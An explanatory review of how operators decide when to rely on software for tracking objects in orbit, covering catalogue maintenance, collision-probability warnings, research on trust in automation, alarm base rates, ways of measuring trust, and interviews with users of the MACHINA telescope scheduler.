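# Trust in automation for tracking objects in orbit: how operators decide when to rely on their tools

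## How objects in orbit are tracked and what the software does

Space situational awareness (SSA) is the work of detecting, tracking, identifying and predicting objects in orbit. Radars and telescopes supply the measurements, and software turns them into a catalogue, a maintained list of known objects and their estimated orbits. Satellite companies, space agencies and armed forces use the catalogue to avoid collisions and to watch what others are doing in orbit. The US military now prefers the term "space domain awareness", which also covers threats and space weather. *Mission Delta 2*, the US Space Force's description of the unit that does most of this work for the United States, treats SSA as one part of space domain awareness.

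The European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) put the catalogue at about 47,360 objects on 2 November 2026, and the number of working satellites at about 15,800. *Comparative Analysis of Collision Avoidance Decision-Making Across Organizations* (Ravi, Frueh and colleagues, 2025) gave figures of just over 39,000 and 11,100 for March 2025. In twenty months, the catalogue grew by about a fifth and the working fleet by about two fifths. Launches do not account for all of the growth. ESA's annual Space Environment Report (2026) listed 8,488 newly added objects for 2025, of which 4,409 were satellites and 3,509 were objects nobody could trace to a launch. Some of these were presumably old debris that better sensors had only recently detected. Totals also depend on who is counting. The U.S. Space Force already gave 47,800 tracked objects in April 2025, but that included 17,500 "analyst objects", which sensors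 follow although analysts have not yet tied them firmly to a known launch. Most debris is too small to appear in any of these counts. ESA estimates from a statistical model that there are 1.5 million pieces between 1 and 10 cm.

An operator is anyone who uses SSA tools to make decisions, including people who point telescopes, maintain the catalogue or decide whether a satellite should move. Trust is an operator's attitude that a tool will help reach a goal under uncertainty and risk. Reliance is what the operator does with the tool's output, such as accepting, checking or overriding it. An operator with no time to check may rely on a tool without trusting it much. Calibrated trust matches what the tool can do in the case at hand. Trust above that level is called overtrust, and trust below it is called undertrust.

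### From a sensor to a catalogued orbit

A Chinese Long March 6A upper stage broke up on 12 November 2022, a little over 800 km up. ESA lists the breakup among the events that left the most catalogued debris. The fragments carry no radio, and no owner reports where they are. Each one stays in the catalogue only if someone observes it again before the last prediction of its position is out of date. Custody means keeping track of an object through repeated observation so that it is not lost or confused with another.

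Sensor tasking is the decision, made by a person or a program, about which telescope or radar observes which object and when. In the United States, the 18th Space Defense Squadron, at Vandenberg in California, tasks a worldwide network of sensors. Crews at a single operations centre in Florida run a large radar there and another on Kwajalein Atoll, while telescope crews in Hawaii, in New Mexico and on Diego Garcia mostly observe objects in high orbits. *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teaming for Autonomous Space Sensing* (Fitzgerald, Morris and colleagues, 2024) sorts the work of such telescopes into five jobs that must share the same hours of darkness: routine custody, watching the neighbourhood of a valuable satellite, following an object through manoeuvres, measuring its size, spin and brightness, and searching for undiscovered objects.

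Software does most of the scheduling because the problem is too big to do well by hand. The telescopes see only a small patch of sky at a time, and finding the best schedule for a whole network is NP-hard, which means no fast exact method is known. Programs therefore look for a good schedule rather than the best one, and there is no single agreed measure of how good a schedule is. People set the priorities and change them when an agency suddenly wants a particular object watched. Newer systems, such as the Space Force prototype MACHINA, take a stated objective and work out the individual observations themselves. A tool may or may not show its rationale (the reasons for its output), which for a schedule would be the objective and constraints behind it. A scheduling mistake does little harm at first, because a sensor only looks at something less useful while our fragment waits. If the fragment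 waits too long, it drifts away from its predicted position and the next sensor to look there won't find it.

When a radar detects an object, the pass lasts minutes. In a simulation, Ravi and colleagues assumed one reading a second for two minutes, each with a typical error of 15 metres. Detection is largely automatic, and people calibrate the sensors and check their performance. An undetected calibration fault is worse than ordinary noise because it shifts the sensor's readings of every object in the same direction.

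The readings don't identify the object they came from. Software compares them with the predicted positions of catalogued objects and picks the match. If nothing fits, the result is an uncorrelated target, which could be a new object or a catalogued one that has moved unexpectedly. Some objects move so unpredictably that their observations are never linked, and ESA notes that these stay out of the catalogue. Analysts work through the observations that the software leaves unmatched. The software can miss a match or make a wrong one, and the developers who test MACHINA measure both errors. A missed match makes one object look like two, and neither gets the observations it needs. A wrong match is worse because it adds our fragment's readings to the orbit of another piece of debris and spoils a good prediction, with nothing on the screen to show the error.

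Once the match is made, the software refits the orbit and updates the covariance, which describes the estimated uncertainty of the object's position and velocity and how the errors vary together. One can picture it as an ellipsoid around the predicted position, usually stretched along the direction of travel. *Conjunction Assessment Requirements for NASA Spacecraft* (Newman, 2026) showed a NASA satellite with a small ellipsoid and, above it, a piece of debris whose ellipsoid extended past the edge of the picture. The prediction gets worse with time, and faster at low altitude, where drag depends on an upper atmosphere that is hard to forecast.

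Hardly anyone looks at these updates one by one. The 18th's main tool is ATLAS, which the Space Force accepted for operations in September 2025 and which is replacing a system fielded in the 1980s. The software plans sensor use, matches observations, maintains the catalogue and detects manoeuvres. Ayre reports in *ATLAS* that in about six months the squadron used it to process more than 120 launches and generate more than 22.4 million sets of orbital elements. At over 120,000 sets a day, people can inspect the unusual ones but have to accept the rest without checking them.

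### Manoeuvres, close approaches and warnings

Unlike debris, many satellites can manoeuvre. When a satellite turns up away from its predicted path, software flags a possible manoeuvre and an analyst tries to work out what happened. The 18th has a detachment in Colorado that does this for satellites it regards as a threat, often under time pressure. If these analysts miss a manoeuvre, a warning can come late, and a false detection takes their attention from real events. Small manoeuvres are easy to miss because, as ESA points out, tracking data do not show a change smaller than the error in the orbit. ESA also notes that a manoeuvre to avoid debris can look just like routine orbit keeping. A missed manoeuvre also affects collision warnings, because every later prediction is based on an orbit the satellite has left.

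A conjunction is a predicted close approach between two objects in orbit. Finding conjunctions is called screening, and computers do all of it. Wolff, Ramos and colleagues (2025) describe the process in *Conjunction Assessment Performance and Operational Comparisons*. Software projects the orbits forward, five days for most low-orbit screenings and ten for high orbits, and moves an imaginary box along with each protected satellite. If our fragment enters the box, the system issues a conjunction data message (CDM), the standard report of the predicted time, miss distance and uncertainty. It issues further messages as new observations come in.

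Two US services now do this. The 19th Space Defense Squadron, in Virginia, has screened for the military and for outside satellite owners since 2022. The Office of Space Commerce, a civil agency, is taking over the service to civil and commercial owners with its Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS), which starts from the same orbits supplied by the 18th. Once a day, the 19th compares everything in low orbit with everything else and makes a "concern list" of objects in any conjunction with a collision chance above one in ten million. Its other low-orbit catalogue screenings that day cover only the list, so it can miss a conjunction that becomes dangerous before the next full comparison. Wolff and colleagues attribute this to limited computing power when the system was built. TraCSS screens every satellite against the whole catalogue every four hours. In one low-orbit case that Wolff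 and colleagues followed, big changes appeared in TraCSS first, commonly by four to eight hours.

The number most people look at in a CDM is the probability of collision (PoC), the computed chance that two objects collide in a conjunction, given their estimated positions and covariances. The usual calculation freezes the encounter at closest approach and flattens it onto the plane at right angles to the relative velocity:

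PoC = 1 / (2π√|C|) × ∬ exp[ −½ (r − s)ᵀ C⁻¹ (r − s) ] dx dy, over x² + y² ≤ d²

Here r = (x, y) is a point in that plane, s is the predicted position of one object relative to the other, C is their combined covariance in the plane, |C| is its determinant, and d is the sum of the objects' radii. The uncertainties in the two positions combine into one bell-shaped distribution, and the PoC is the share of that distribution inside the disc of radius d, where the objects would touch.

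The inputs to the PoC formula are less precise than the formula itself. Wolff and colleagues explain that the military system assumes a radius of 1 metre for debris, 3 for a rocket body and 5 for any satellite unless an owner has supplied a figure, and that TraCSS began with the same defaults. The PoC is roughly proportional to the square of the combined radius. If the satellite in our fragment's path actually has a radius of 2 metres, the combined radius is 3 metres instead of 6, and the reported PoC is about four times too high. The covariance can also be misleading, in ways that depend on the quality of the data used to calculate it.

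### Who acts on a warning

The warning goes to whoever controls the satellite. Large owners have their own small collision-avoidance teams. The five organisations that Ravi and colleagues surveyed, among them ESA and the German Aerospace Center, had between two and seven analysts each, and three of the five kept someone on call around the clock. Software screens the orbits, computes the risk and can design a manoeuvre. At many organisations a person still decides whether to carry it out, while SpaceX automates that decision with a PoC threshold. Failing to make a necessary manoeuvre could destroy the satellite and leave a cloud of debris, while an unnecessary one uses fuel and interrupts the mission. If the other object is also a working satellite, the two owners have to agree on who moves, and the analysts told Ravi and colleagues that this step is not currently automated.

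Warnings reach NASA's robotic missions through a NASA team. Its analysts at Vandenberg screen each satellite along two paths, one from the mission team that includes planned manoeuvres and one from tracking data that does not. Other owners pay a commercial SSA provider, a company that sells tracking data, analysis or both. *Traffic Coordination System for Space* (2026), an April briefing by the Office of Space Commerce, recommends such companies for anything beyond basic warnings. It also says that with many suppliers, national and regional centres that do not coordinate may send an owner conflicting information about the same event. The owner then has to decide which tool to rely on.

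These services now cover a large part of the fleet. By December 2026 TraCSS had 94 pilot organisations with more than 15,635 satellites, up from 35 organisations and about 10,700 satellites in April. Europe's counterpart, EU SST, supports more than 690 satellites, according to EUSPA's *EU SST at 10* (2026). The Office of Space Commerce states on its TraCSS web page that it provides the service "as is", with no warranty that the data are free of error.

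Alerts are harder to count than objects because organisations use different thresholds. ESA uses a PoC of one in a million as the level at which an owner might start watching an event more closely, well below the level for moving the satellite. Ravi and colleagues cite more than 43,000 conjunctions a month above that level in low orbit. An undated factsheet from EU SST gives 4,345 high-risk close approaches in a year for 570 spacecraft, fewer than eight each. SpaceX's Starlink satellites made over 355,000 avoidance manoeuvres in the year to May 2026, around 40 each, as Space.com reported from the company's filings in *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*. Starlink orbits are crowded, but much of that gap probably comes from different thresholds, and SpaceX calls its own "industry-leading". Alerts are clearly increasing. In September 2020 the military was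 issuing about 25 high-interest warnings a day for some 3,200 active satellites, according to the U.S. Air Force's *18 SPCS now predicts debris-on-debris collisions in space*, and NASA reports a large increase since that year in the events its own team handles.

### Why operators seldom learn whether a tool was right

Operators get some feedback on the early steps of tracking. A radar aimed at a fragment's predicted position either detects it or does not, and the next pass shows how far off the predicted orbit was. Operators get almost no feedback on collision warnings because collisions are rare. ESA counts 661 confirmed break-ups in orbit from 1957 to the end of 2025 and attributes 0.89% of them, or about six, to collisions. Another 2.5% or so were probably caused by impacts with something too small to identify.

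Suppose a tool reports a probability of collision (PoC) of one in 10,000, a common threshold for a manoeuvre, and the analyst decides not to move the satellite. The objects will miss each other 9,999 times out of 10,000 if that figure is right, and 999 times out of 1,000 if the true risk is ten times higher, so a miss gives the analyst almost no evidence about which is correct. Even if the reported risk is right, an analyst who let two such events pass every week would wait about 96 years, on average, for the first collision. If the satellite does move, the predicted encounter never happens, and nobody finds out whether the fuel was wasted.

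Stilwell, Quakenbush and colleagues, in *Human Factors for Space Operators*, describe the same difficulty in aviation, where accidents are now so rare that safety managers can no longer learn mainly from them. They want space organisations to collect reports of errors and near misses instead. These reports would help with human mistakes but less with a PoC, because a near miss in orbit is itself mostly a computed quantity.

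Developers have had to find substitutes for real outcomes, such as simulation. Ravi and colleagues gave analysts 30 conjunctions adapted from an ESA competition, but these have no definitive right answer. They then built 8,000 artificial conjunctions, half of them collisions, so that they could mark decisions as right or wrong. However, the artificial events contain only the errors the researchers thought to include.

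Another substitute is agreement with an older system. Wolff and colleagues fed TraCSS the same inputs as its military predecessor and compared 72,356 CDMs from each. Every message had a counterpart, and only five pairs differed, by trivial amounts. In a comparison under normal operating conditions, about 10% of the military system's messages had no TraCSS counterpart, which the team attributed to newer orbits and atmospheric data. This is good evidence that TraCSS reproduces the old system but weak evidence that either is accurate, because both run the same underlying code and would share its faults. Wolff and colleagues acknowledge this, and explain that a programme of tests for objective accuracy would have been part of building new software from scratch, for which there was not enough time or money.

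Claims about how well the whole arrangement works have the same problem. In *The confidence deficit in space*, Oltrogge reports an estimate by his company, COMSPOC, that typical operators may be removing only 7% of the actual collision risk. COMSPOC sells SSA software and data, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but six collisions are far too few to show that the estimate is wrong.

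## When reliance is justified and how it is measured

Operators seldom learn whether a tool was right, so they must use other evidence to decide how far to rely on it, such as its record in tests, how it works and the consequences of a mistake. Researchers studied this decision in cockpits and factories long before anyone studied it in satellite tracking, and most of the terms come from that earlier work.

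### Where the account of trust comes from

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used "misuse" to mean relying on automation too much and "disuse" to mean neglecting or underusing it. They used "abuse" for designers and managers automating a job without considering the people who will work with the result, and argued that this encourages both misuse and disuse. Lee and See (2004) give an example of misuse in *Trust in automation*. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In their example of disuse, some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

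Lee and See explain both mistakes partly by trust, which they define as an attitude. Beliefs about a tool shape the attitude, the attitude shapes what the operator intends to do, and the intention leads to reliance unless something prevents it, which often happens. For example, an analyst may trust a manoeuvre detector and mean to consult it but run out of time, or may trust it but trust their own judgement more. An operator's behaviour therefore doesn't directly show how much they trust a tool.

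Another widely used definition, from research on people at work, appears in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which treats trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control them. In this model, trust and perceived risk together determine whether a person actually takes the risk. An analyst could trust a screening tool equally for two satellites and still accept its all-clear only for the cheaper one. The paper also separates trust from cooperation. An employee may work smoothly with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. Similarly, an analyst may accept a tool's output because the procedure requires it, and a log of the decisions would look the same as if the analyst trusted the tool.

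Mayer and colleagues hold that people judge whether someone deserves trust by that person's ability (skill at the task), integrity (keeping to principles the truster accepts) and benevolence (good intentions towards the truster). Lee and See match these with three kinds of information about a tool: performance (what it does and how reliably), process (how its algorithms work and whether they suit the situation) and purpose (what its designers meant it for). A manoeuvre detector's performance is its record of hits and false alarms. Its process might be a test for sudden jumps in an orbit, which would suit short engine burns better than weeks of gentle thrust. If its purpose is to keep the catalogue accurate, an analyst who uses it to judge a foreign operator's intentions is relying on it for something it wasn't designed to do.

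Benevolence and purpose are a poor match. Mayer and colleagues limited their definition to parties who seem to act with a will of their own, and software has no goodwill towards anyone. Whether an operator uses a tool as its designers intended is a useful but separate question. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless draws on the same three factors in proposing a scale for judging when autonomous space systems are ready for use.

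Trust also varies with the person and the circumstances. Hobbs and colleagues use the three layers of trust that Hoff and Bashir set out in 2015. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, situational trust depends on the task, the setting and the operator's state of mind, and learned trust comes from experience with the particular system. Disposition matters most when a tool is new. The evidence about who is disposed to trust is thin and conflicting. Hobbs and colleagues cite research in which older adults were more likely to trust automation, while *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) cites a survey of 18,000 adults in which younger generations trusted AI more. SSA analysts who work with collision probabilities have little basis for learned trust, because they see almost no outcomes.

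Alarcon and Capiola (2025), two researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, have since restated the whole account for AI in *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence*. They distinguish sharply between the tool and its user. Cues, meaning whatever the tool displays, belong to the tool. The user forms perceptions of the tool's performance, process and purpose, and attitudes and behaviour follow from those perceptions. For example, a covariance on the screen is a cue, but it does not help an analyst who cannot interpret it.

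Alarcon and Capiola also sort attitudes by how positive the user feels and how much mental effort the user spends. At an appropriate level of effort, positive feeling leads to trust and negative feeling to distrust, and either can be correct. Too much effort leads to curiosity or suspicion, and too little leads to complacency or under-reliance. Distrusting a bad tool is therefore a success in this scheme, whereas Lee and See used "distrust" for trust that falls short of what the tool can do. The scheme is a set of propositions for others to test, and it inconsistently classes under-reliance, a behavior, as an attitude.

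### When a warning is worth acting on

None of this settles whether an operator ought to act on a particular warning. Decision theory has a simple rule for that. Act when

p × L > C

where p is the probability that the warning is true, L is the loss that acting would avoid, and C is the cost of acting. Dividing both sides by L gives a threshold, p > C/L. Suppose, with invented figures, that a collision would cost $50 million and a manoeuvre would cost $5,000 in fuel and lost observations. The owner should then move the satellite when the probability exceeds one in 10,000. An owner who uses that common threshold is in effect treating a collision as 10,000 times as costly as a manoeuvre.

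L covers only the loss that the action prevents, so a manoeuvre that removes half the risk is worth half as much. L should also include harm to others, because debris from a collision endangers everyone's satellites. An owner who counts only the lost spacecraft will wait for too high a probability before moving. The probability p is for the case at hand, given everything the operator knows, so it may differ from the figure on the screen. If default object sizes make a reported PoC four times too high, an owner who moves at a reported one in 10,000 is moving at an actual probability of one in 40,000.

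Acting can also mean something cheap, such as asking for another observation. A warning may justify that long before it justifies a manoeuvre.

### Why alarms and silences deserve different reliance

People easily mistake a tool's accuracy for the probability that its warning is true. Take an invented manoeuvre detector that catches 95% of manoeuvres and wrongly flags 5% of quiet cases, and suppose that 10 cases in every 1,000 are manoeuvres. Over 10,000 cases the results would be:

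| | Manoeuvre | No manoeuvre | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Silence | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms are true, or about 16%. Of the 9,410 silences, 9,405 are right, which is over 99.9%. The alarms do badly because quiet cases outnumber manoeuvres by 99 to 1, so a small error rate among the quiet cases produces far more alarms than the manoeuvres do. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer without the table:

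P(manoeuvre | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16

The 99.9% makes the detector look somewhat better than it is, because someone who always answered "no manoeuvre" without looking at the data would be right 99% of the time. A fairer measure is how far each output changes the probability of a manoeuvre. That probability is one in 100 before anyone looks, about one in six after an alarm, and about one in 1,900 after a silence, so both outputs are informative.

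Suppose that investigating a case takes an analyst 20 minutes, and that missing a manoeuvre means ten hours of work later to find the satellite again. Under the expected-cost rule, the analyst should investigate when the probability of a manoeuvre is above 20/600, or one in 30. That means investigating every alarm, even though five in six are false, and not investigating when there is no alarm. If the response were to take a telescope off other work, with a loss equivalent to three hours of work, the threshold would be 30% and an alarm alone would not be enough to justify it.

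The share of alarms that are true depends as much on the mix of cases as on the detector. If 10% of cases were manoeuvres, 68% of the same detector's alarms would be true. On dead satellites, which cannot manoeuvre, every alarm would be false. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and observe that the problem often starts when designers set the trade-off between false alarms and misses without considering how rare the condition is. In the example, the designers would have to cut the false-flag rate from 5% to just under 1% for half of the alarms to be true, and a stricter setting would normally miss more manoeuvres.

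Researchers call acting on a tool's alarm compliance, and holding off when the tool is silent reliance in the narrow sense. An operator of this detector has good reason to rely heavily on its silence and to treat its alarms as leads to investigate. A questionnaire that asks only how much the operator relies on the detector will mix the two responses.

### Accepting and rejecting advice

An experimenter who knows the right answers can sort each of an operator's decisions into one of four boxes:

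| | The tool's advice is right | The tool's advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operator accepts | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance (misuse) |
| Operator rejects | Under-reliance (disuse) | Appropriate rejection |

The boxes record how a decision turned out, which does not always show whether it was sensible. An analyst who investigates one of the detector's 495 false alarms lands in the over-reliance box, even though the expected-cost rule supports investigating. A more basic difficulty, which Alarcon and Capiola point out, is that users outside the laboratory do not know whether the output is right.

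A trust score or acceptance rate can look excellent even when an operator often accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. For example, if a tool answers yes-or-no questions and is right in 80 cases out of 100, two analysts might each accept 80 of its answers and rate their trust at 80%, matching the tool's record. One rejects the 20 wrong answers and decides correctly every time. The other rejects 20 at random, which on average means rejecting 16 right answers and accepting 16 wrong ones. That analyst makes only 68 correct decisions on average, compared with 80 from accepting every answer.

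The second analyst's trust is calibrated on average, but it lacks what Lee and See call resolution and specificity. Resolution is how precisely trust reflects differences in capability, and it is poor when a large change in the tool's capability barely changes trust. Specificity is the extent to which trust is tied to particular functions and moments instead of the whole system over the long run. The 18th's ATLAS software matches observations and detects manoeuvres, and an operator might have good reason to trust it more for one than the other. Trust in a predicted orbit at low altitude should likewise fall when the upper atmosphere is disturbed. A rating of eight out of ten for "the system" could be right on average but wrong for every function, so that the operator checks too much where the tool is strong and too little where it is weak.

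Even good calibration does not guarantee better decisions. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by a US expert committee, notes conflicting experimental results and cites an explanation by Chiou and Lee. If a person and a machine tend to do well and badly on the same cases, it makes little difference which of them one trusts. This could be common in SSA because an analyst and the software often work from the same tracking data, so a biased sensor would mislead both.

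The committee also relays the argument that relying on a machine that does a task worse than a person can be right if it frees the person for something more important. An analyst who checked the ordinary orbit updates would have no time left for the strange ones. A study that scored only the accuracy of the ordinary updates would count leaving them to the machine as over-reliance, although the squadron as a whole might be better off.

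### Questionnaires, behaviour and bodily signals

Nobody can observe trust directly. Konaev and colleagues describe three ways to measure it indirectly: asking people about it, watching what they do, and recording signals from their bodies.

Questionnaires are the usual standard for measuring trust. A common one, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000, has 12 items about an automated system. *Estimation of Subjectively Reported Trust, Mental Workload, and Situation Awareness* (Kintz, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) lists three drawbacks: operators have to stop or finish their task before answering, the answers give one reading for the whole period, and other researchers have found biases in Jian's questionnaire. Self-reports can also be poor predictors of behavior. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment that used a questionnaire meant to identify people prone to complacency about automation.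 When the automation's reliability stayed constant, high scorers caught 53% of its failures and low scorers caught 19%, the reverse of what one would expect.

Measuring trust through behaviour doesn't require operators to do anything extra. Kintz and colleagues tested whether it could replace a trust questionnaire in a spacecraft-docking simulator. Fifteen people each flew 12 approaches. At the end of each approach, an automated adviser recommended one of two voltage settings, and the participant could follow it at once or wait and watch a noisy gauge that settled over time. The researchers used the seconds before the participant confirmed a setting as their measure of trust, with similar measures for workload and awareness of the situation. These measures alone could not accurately estimate what participants reported, but they worked well once the researchers added information about the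 task or the participant's background.

A pause is hard to interpret without that context, since a participant might hesitate because the adviser seemed unreliable or because the gauge had settled near the middle. Alarcon and Capiola add that people sometimes press the wrong button. They also object to recording reliance as yes or no, since an operator can check a tool's output for two seconds or ten minutes, and the time spent may be more informative than the final choice.

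Bodily signals could provide a continuous measure of trust without the need to ask operators questions. In the most ambitious recent attempt, *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025) at the University of Colorado had 12 people supervise a simulated system that looked for troop movements in satellite data. The task was remote monitoring of the ground rather than SSA, although participants also suggested places for the satellites to image. Each participant used a different version of the system on each of four days. Two versions were right 67% of the time and two were right 84% of the time, and within each pair one used terse language and the other more natural language. Every 45 seconds the task stopped and the participant moved a slider to show how much they trusted the system, which produced 2,304 ratings in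 total.

Meanwhile six types of sensor recorded heart activity, breathing, skin conductance, eye movements, electrical activity in the brain and oxygen levels in the brain's blood. Rindfuss and colleagues combined these with button clicks and background questionnaires to get 680 candidate measures, and an algorithm picked the ones that best predicted the slider. To test the result, they set aside one trial in six from every participant and every session, fitted the model to the rest, and repeated this ten times with different trials set aside. The average Q² on the unseen trials was 0.64. Q² compares the model's errors with those of someone who always guesses the average rating:

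Q² = 1 − Σ(rating − prediction)² / Σ(rating − average rating)²

A perfect model scores 1 and the constant guess scores 0, so this model had about 64% less squared error than the constant guess. Its typical error was about 13% of the slider's length.

That is a good result for a quantity that can change within a minute. Given data from a particular person using a particular system on a particular day, the model can predict that person's other ratings from the same day fairly well. The published score does not show that the model would work on a new operator, because it comes entirely from people whose other trials the model had already used. Rindfuss and colleagues acknowledge that predictions get worse when they leave a whole person out, but don't say by how much. Some participants rated their trust steadily high or low, so part of the score may come from telling these people apart rather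 than from tracking changes in anyone's trust. The model did worst on participants whose trust swung sharply, who are presumably the ones a supervisor would most want to know about.

The candidate measures were also not all physiological, since one was a rating participants gave after each trial of how much they had relied on the system's recommendations. Each model used about 320 measures on average, many of them overlapping, so the study cannot establish which signals carry information about trust.

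A more basic limit is that the model predicts the trust participants would report on the slider, whether or not that trust is justified. If someone confidently trusts a system that is wrong a third of the time, a correct prediction would be a high number. Detecting overtrust would still require comparing that number with the system's actual performance, which SSA operators usually don't know. Rindfuss and colleagues also concede that operators could not realistically wear all six types of sensor at work, and suggest that one or two might eventually be enough.

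## What operators of space sensors said they need

Few researchers have studied trust by asking people who run space sensors what they would need before relying on a new tool. Fitzgerald and colleagues did this in 2024 for MACHINA, the US Space Force software that schedules telescopes.

### From an objective to a schedule

To use MACHINA, an operator enters an objective, a broad job such as maintaining the catalogue or searching for objects, with a start time, an end time and a priority. MACHINA breaks the objective into intents, each with a target and the constraints on observing it. The intents lead to collection requests, each for one telescope to observe one target. A scheduler then fits the requests into the timetable that it finds scores best on a reward function, a formula that staff can adjust for how much a set of observations is worth. Other software can also submit objectives and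 intents, so some of the work in the queue may not come from a person.

Suppose an operator in Hawaii asks for custody of 200 satellites in high orbits overnight, and in the morning 20 of them have no new observation. The reason could be cloud, a telescope under repair, a more urgent objective entered by someone in Colorado, or a reward function that gave those 20 a low value. An operator who had picked the observations by hand would know the reason, but one using MACHINA can't tell from the timetable alone.

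### How the researchers asked

Fitzgerald and colleagues used cognitive task analysis, a set of methods for studying how experienced people make decisions at work. Their interviews followed the "human-machine teaming knowledge audit" from *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018). The guide was written for developers at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. McDermott and colleagues condensed research on how people work with automation into ten themes, including observability (whether people can see what the software is doing) and directability (whether they can redirect it). Interviewers using the audit ask about particular incidents, because experts often answer in generalities. They might ask about a time when a system confused its user, which conditions make it unreliable, or what the person would not want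 an intelligent robot to do for them.

The interviewees came from three groups. User-developers test new MACHINA features on telescopes in Hawaii, Colorado and elsewhere, and measure how often the software goes wrong. The other two groups, both future users, were members of the 18th Space Defense Squadron's detachment, who watch satellites they regard as threats, and operators of GEODSS, the Space Force's network of telescopes for high orbits.

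The paper is inconsistent about how many people took part. The text gives eight: three user-developers, four members of the detachment and one GEODSS operator. The participant table lists seven, with only three from the detachment. The researchers also held a group session with four detachment members, so the fourth may have attended only that, but Fitzgerald and colleagues don't explain the difference. The seven people in the table had between nine months and 40 years of experience. The GEODSS operator had the most, with more years than the other six combined.

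Three researchers attended each 60-minute interview. They asked about the person's job and its hardest tasks, described MACHINA, asked about a time when the person had to improvise, and then went through the audit. This was a lot for one hour, since McDermott and colleagues allow 90 minutes, with 60 for the audit alone. They suggest dropping the improvisation question when time is short. The researchers could not record in the detachment's building, so they relied on handwritten notes there.

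At least two researchers then separately read the notes from each interview, looking for "cognitive requirements", meaning things that the operator and the software together must be able to notice, work out or decide. All three researchers separately sorted these under four headings for trust and settled their differences in meetings. They found 22 requirements, but the paper gives only some of them, with one worked example for each of the audit's seven groups of questions.

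### The seven published needs

When asked about the past and future, one interviewee wanted a preview button that would show a tentative schedule and play it forward, because "75 of those fails" happened for reasons that users could not see. The figure could mean 75% of failed observations or 75 out of some larger number. A preview would also let users try a change and see its effect on the rest of the night before committing any telescopes.

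Under "big picture", operators said they needed to know MACHINA's rationale, including which objectives were driving a schedule. Many also wanted one display showing where each sensor was, what it had to do and whether it was currently observing. They asked to see the software's confidence in the schedule, the schedule's risks, and outside factors such as maintenance and bad weather. With that display, the operator in Hawaii could tell cloud from a competing priority. Interviews can't show whether people make better decisions when they see such reasons, so that would have to be tested in experiments.

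For anomalies, operators wanted an object's history, especially its past manoeuvres and the time of the last observation. One operator described a case where the system missed a satellite. Ideally, MACHINA would adapt by itself, alert the operator once the misses passed a limit the operator had chosen, and suggest where the satellite might be.

The questions about noticing also raised the problem of picking out real manoeuvres in noisy data. An interviewee who wanted automatic manoeuvre detection warned that the current system "would be fooled if two objects changed places during an observation gap", which would result in a wrong match. Many operators also wanted to see how often the sensors return to an object (the revisit rate) and how much of the time that rate fell short of the target. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest that a manoeuvre detector should show the direction of the burn and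 any nearby objects, and that it should propose schedule changes to keep the telescopes from losing the satellite.

The need published under "self-monitoring" was coordination between sites. Operators have little or no information about what other sites are trying to collect. One operator imagined a version of MACHINA that would let someone in Maui see what a colleague in Colorado was scheduling and send them a message. Fitzgerald and colleagues add that operators will have to keep up with MACHINA's strengths and limits as new sensors and features change them. This is sensible, but the interviewee they quote was talking about coordination between people.

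"Job smarts" covers working efficiently. Several operators wanted to reach the same confidence in an object's position with fewer and shorter observations, which would free telescopes for other targets. This conflicts with the worry about objects changing places. Fewer observations mean longer gaps, during which the operator depends entirely on the software's prediction. If MACHINA lengthened the gaps, operators would need better evidence that its predictions were good enough. Fitzgerald and colleagues say that people must understand the reasons for such changes.

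The last group of questions dealt with improvising, and interviewees said they needed people to set the priorities. "I don't want MACHINA generating priority itself," one said. Another wanted a person to give final approval before any schedule ran.

### Four headings for trust

Fitzgerald and colleagues started from the ability, benevolence and integrity of Mayer's account of trust between people, and rewrote each one to fit software:

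| Heading | Question about the software | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Can it do what I need? | Finding real manoeuvres in noisy data |
| Benevolence | Do we share a picture of the situation, and does it help us think together? | Coordinating with other sites |
| Integrity | Does it perform as people expect? | Showing the rationale for a schedule |
| Task assignment | Are people willing to hand this task over? | Keeping priorities in human hands |

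Fitzgerald and colleagues' version of benevolence doesn't require software to have good intentions, which was the weak point in applying Mayer's framework to tools. However, it overlaps with ability. They describe ability as competence in calculation and benevolence as competence in serving the mission, so a tool that coordinates telescopes well across sites could fit under either.

Defining integrity as meeting operators' expectations leaves out the shared principles that Mayer's definition required. If MACHINA neglected small debris every night, operators would soon come to expect it, and the software would meet their expectations while pursuing the wrong goal. The interviewees asked for more than predictability, since they wanted to check that a schedule reflected their priorities.

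Fitzgerald and colleagues added task assignment from research on human-machine teams, not from Mayer. It covers tasks that people think software should not do without human approval, for cultural or ethical reasons. This is more a judgement about authority than a belief about the tool. An operator could think MACHINA is excellent at scheduling and still refuse to let it decide what matters, because a commander's intentions may have changed since the software was last updated.

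### The screen the operators drew

In the group session, the detachment's four members used a whiteboard to draw the scheduling display they wanted. The researchers redrew it as two mock-ups.

A timeline runs across the top. Operators could scroll forward to see planned observations or back to see past ones, with successful observations in green and missed ones in red. Over time, they would see how often MACHINA's plans work. But if green means only that a telescope made the planned observation, an observation that the software matched to the wrong object would also be green.

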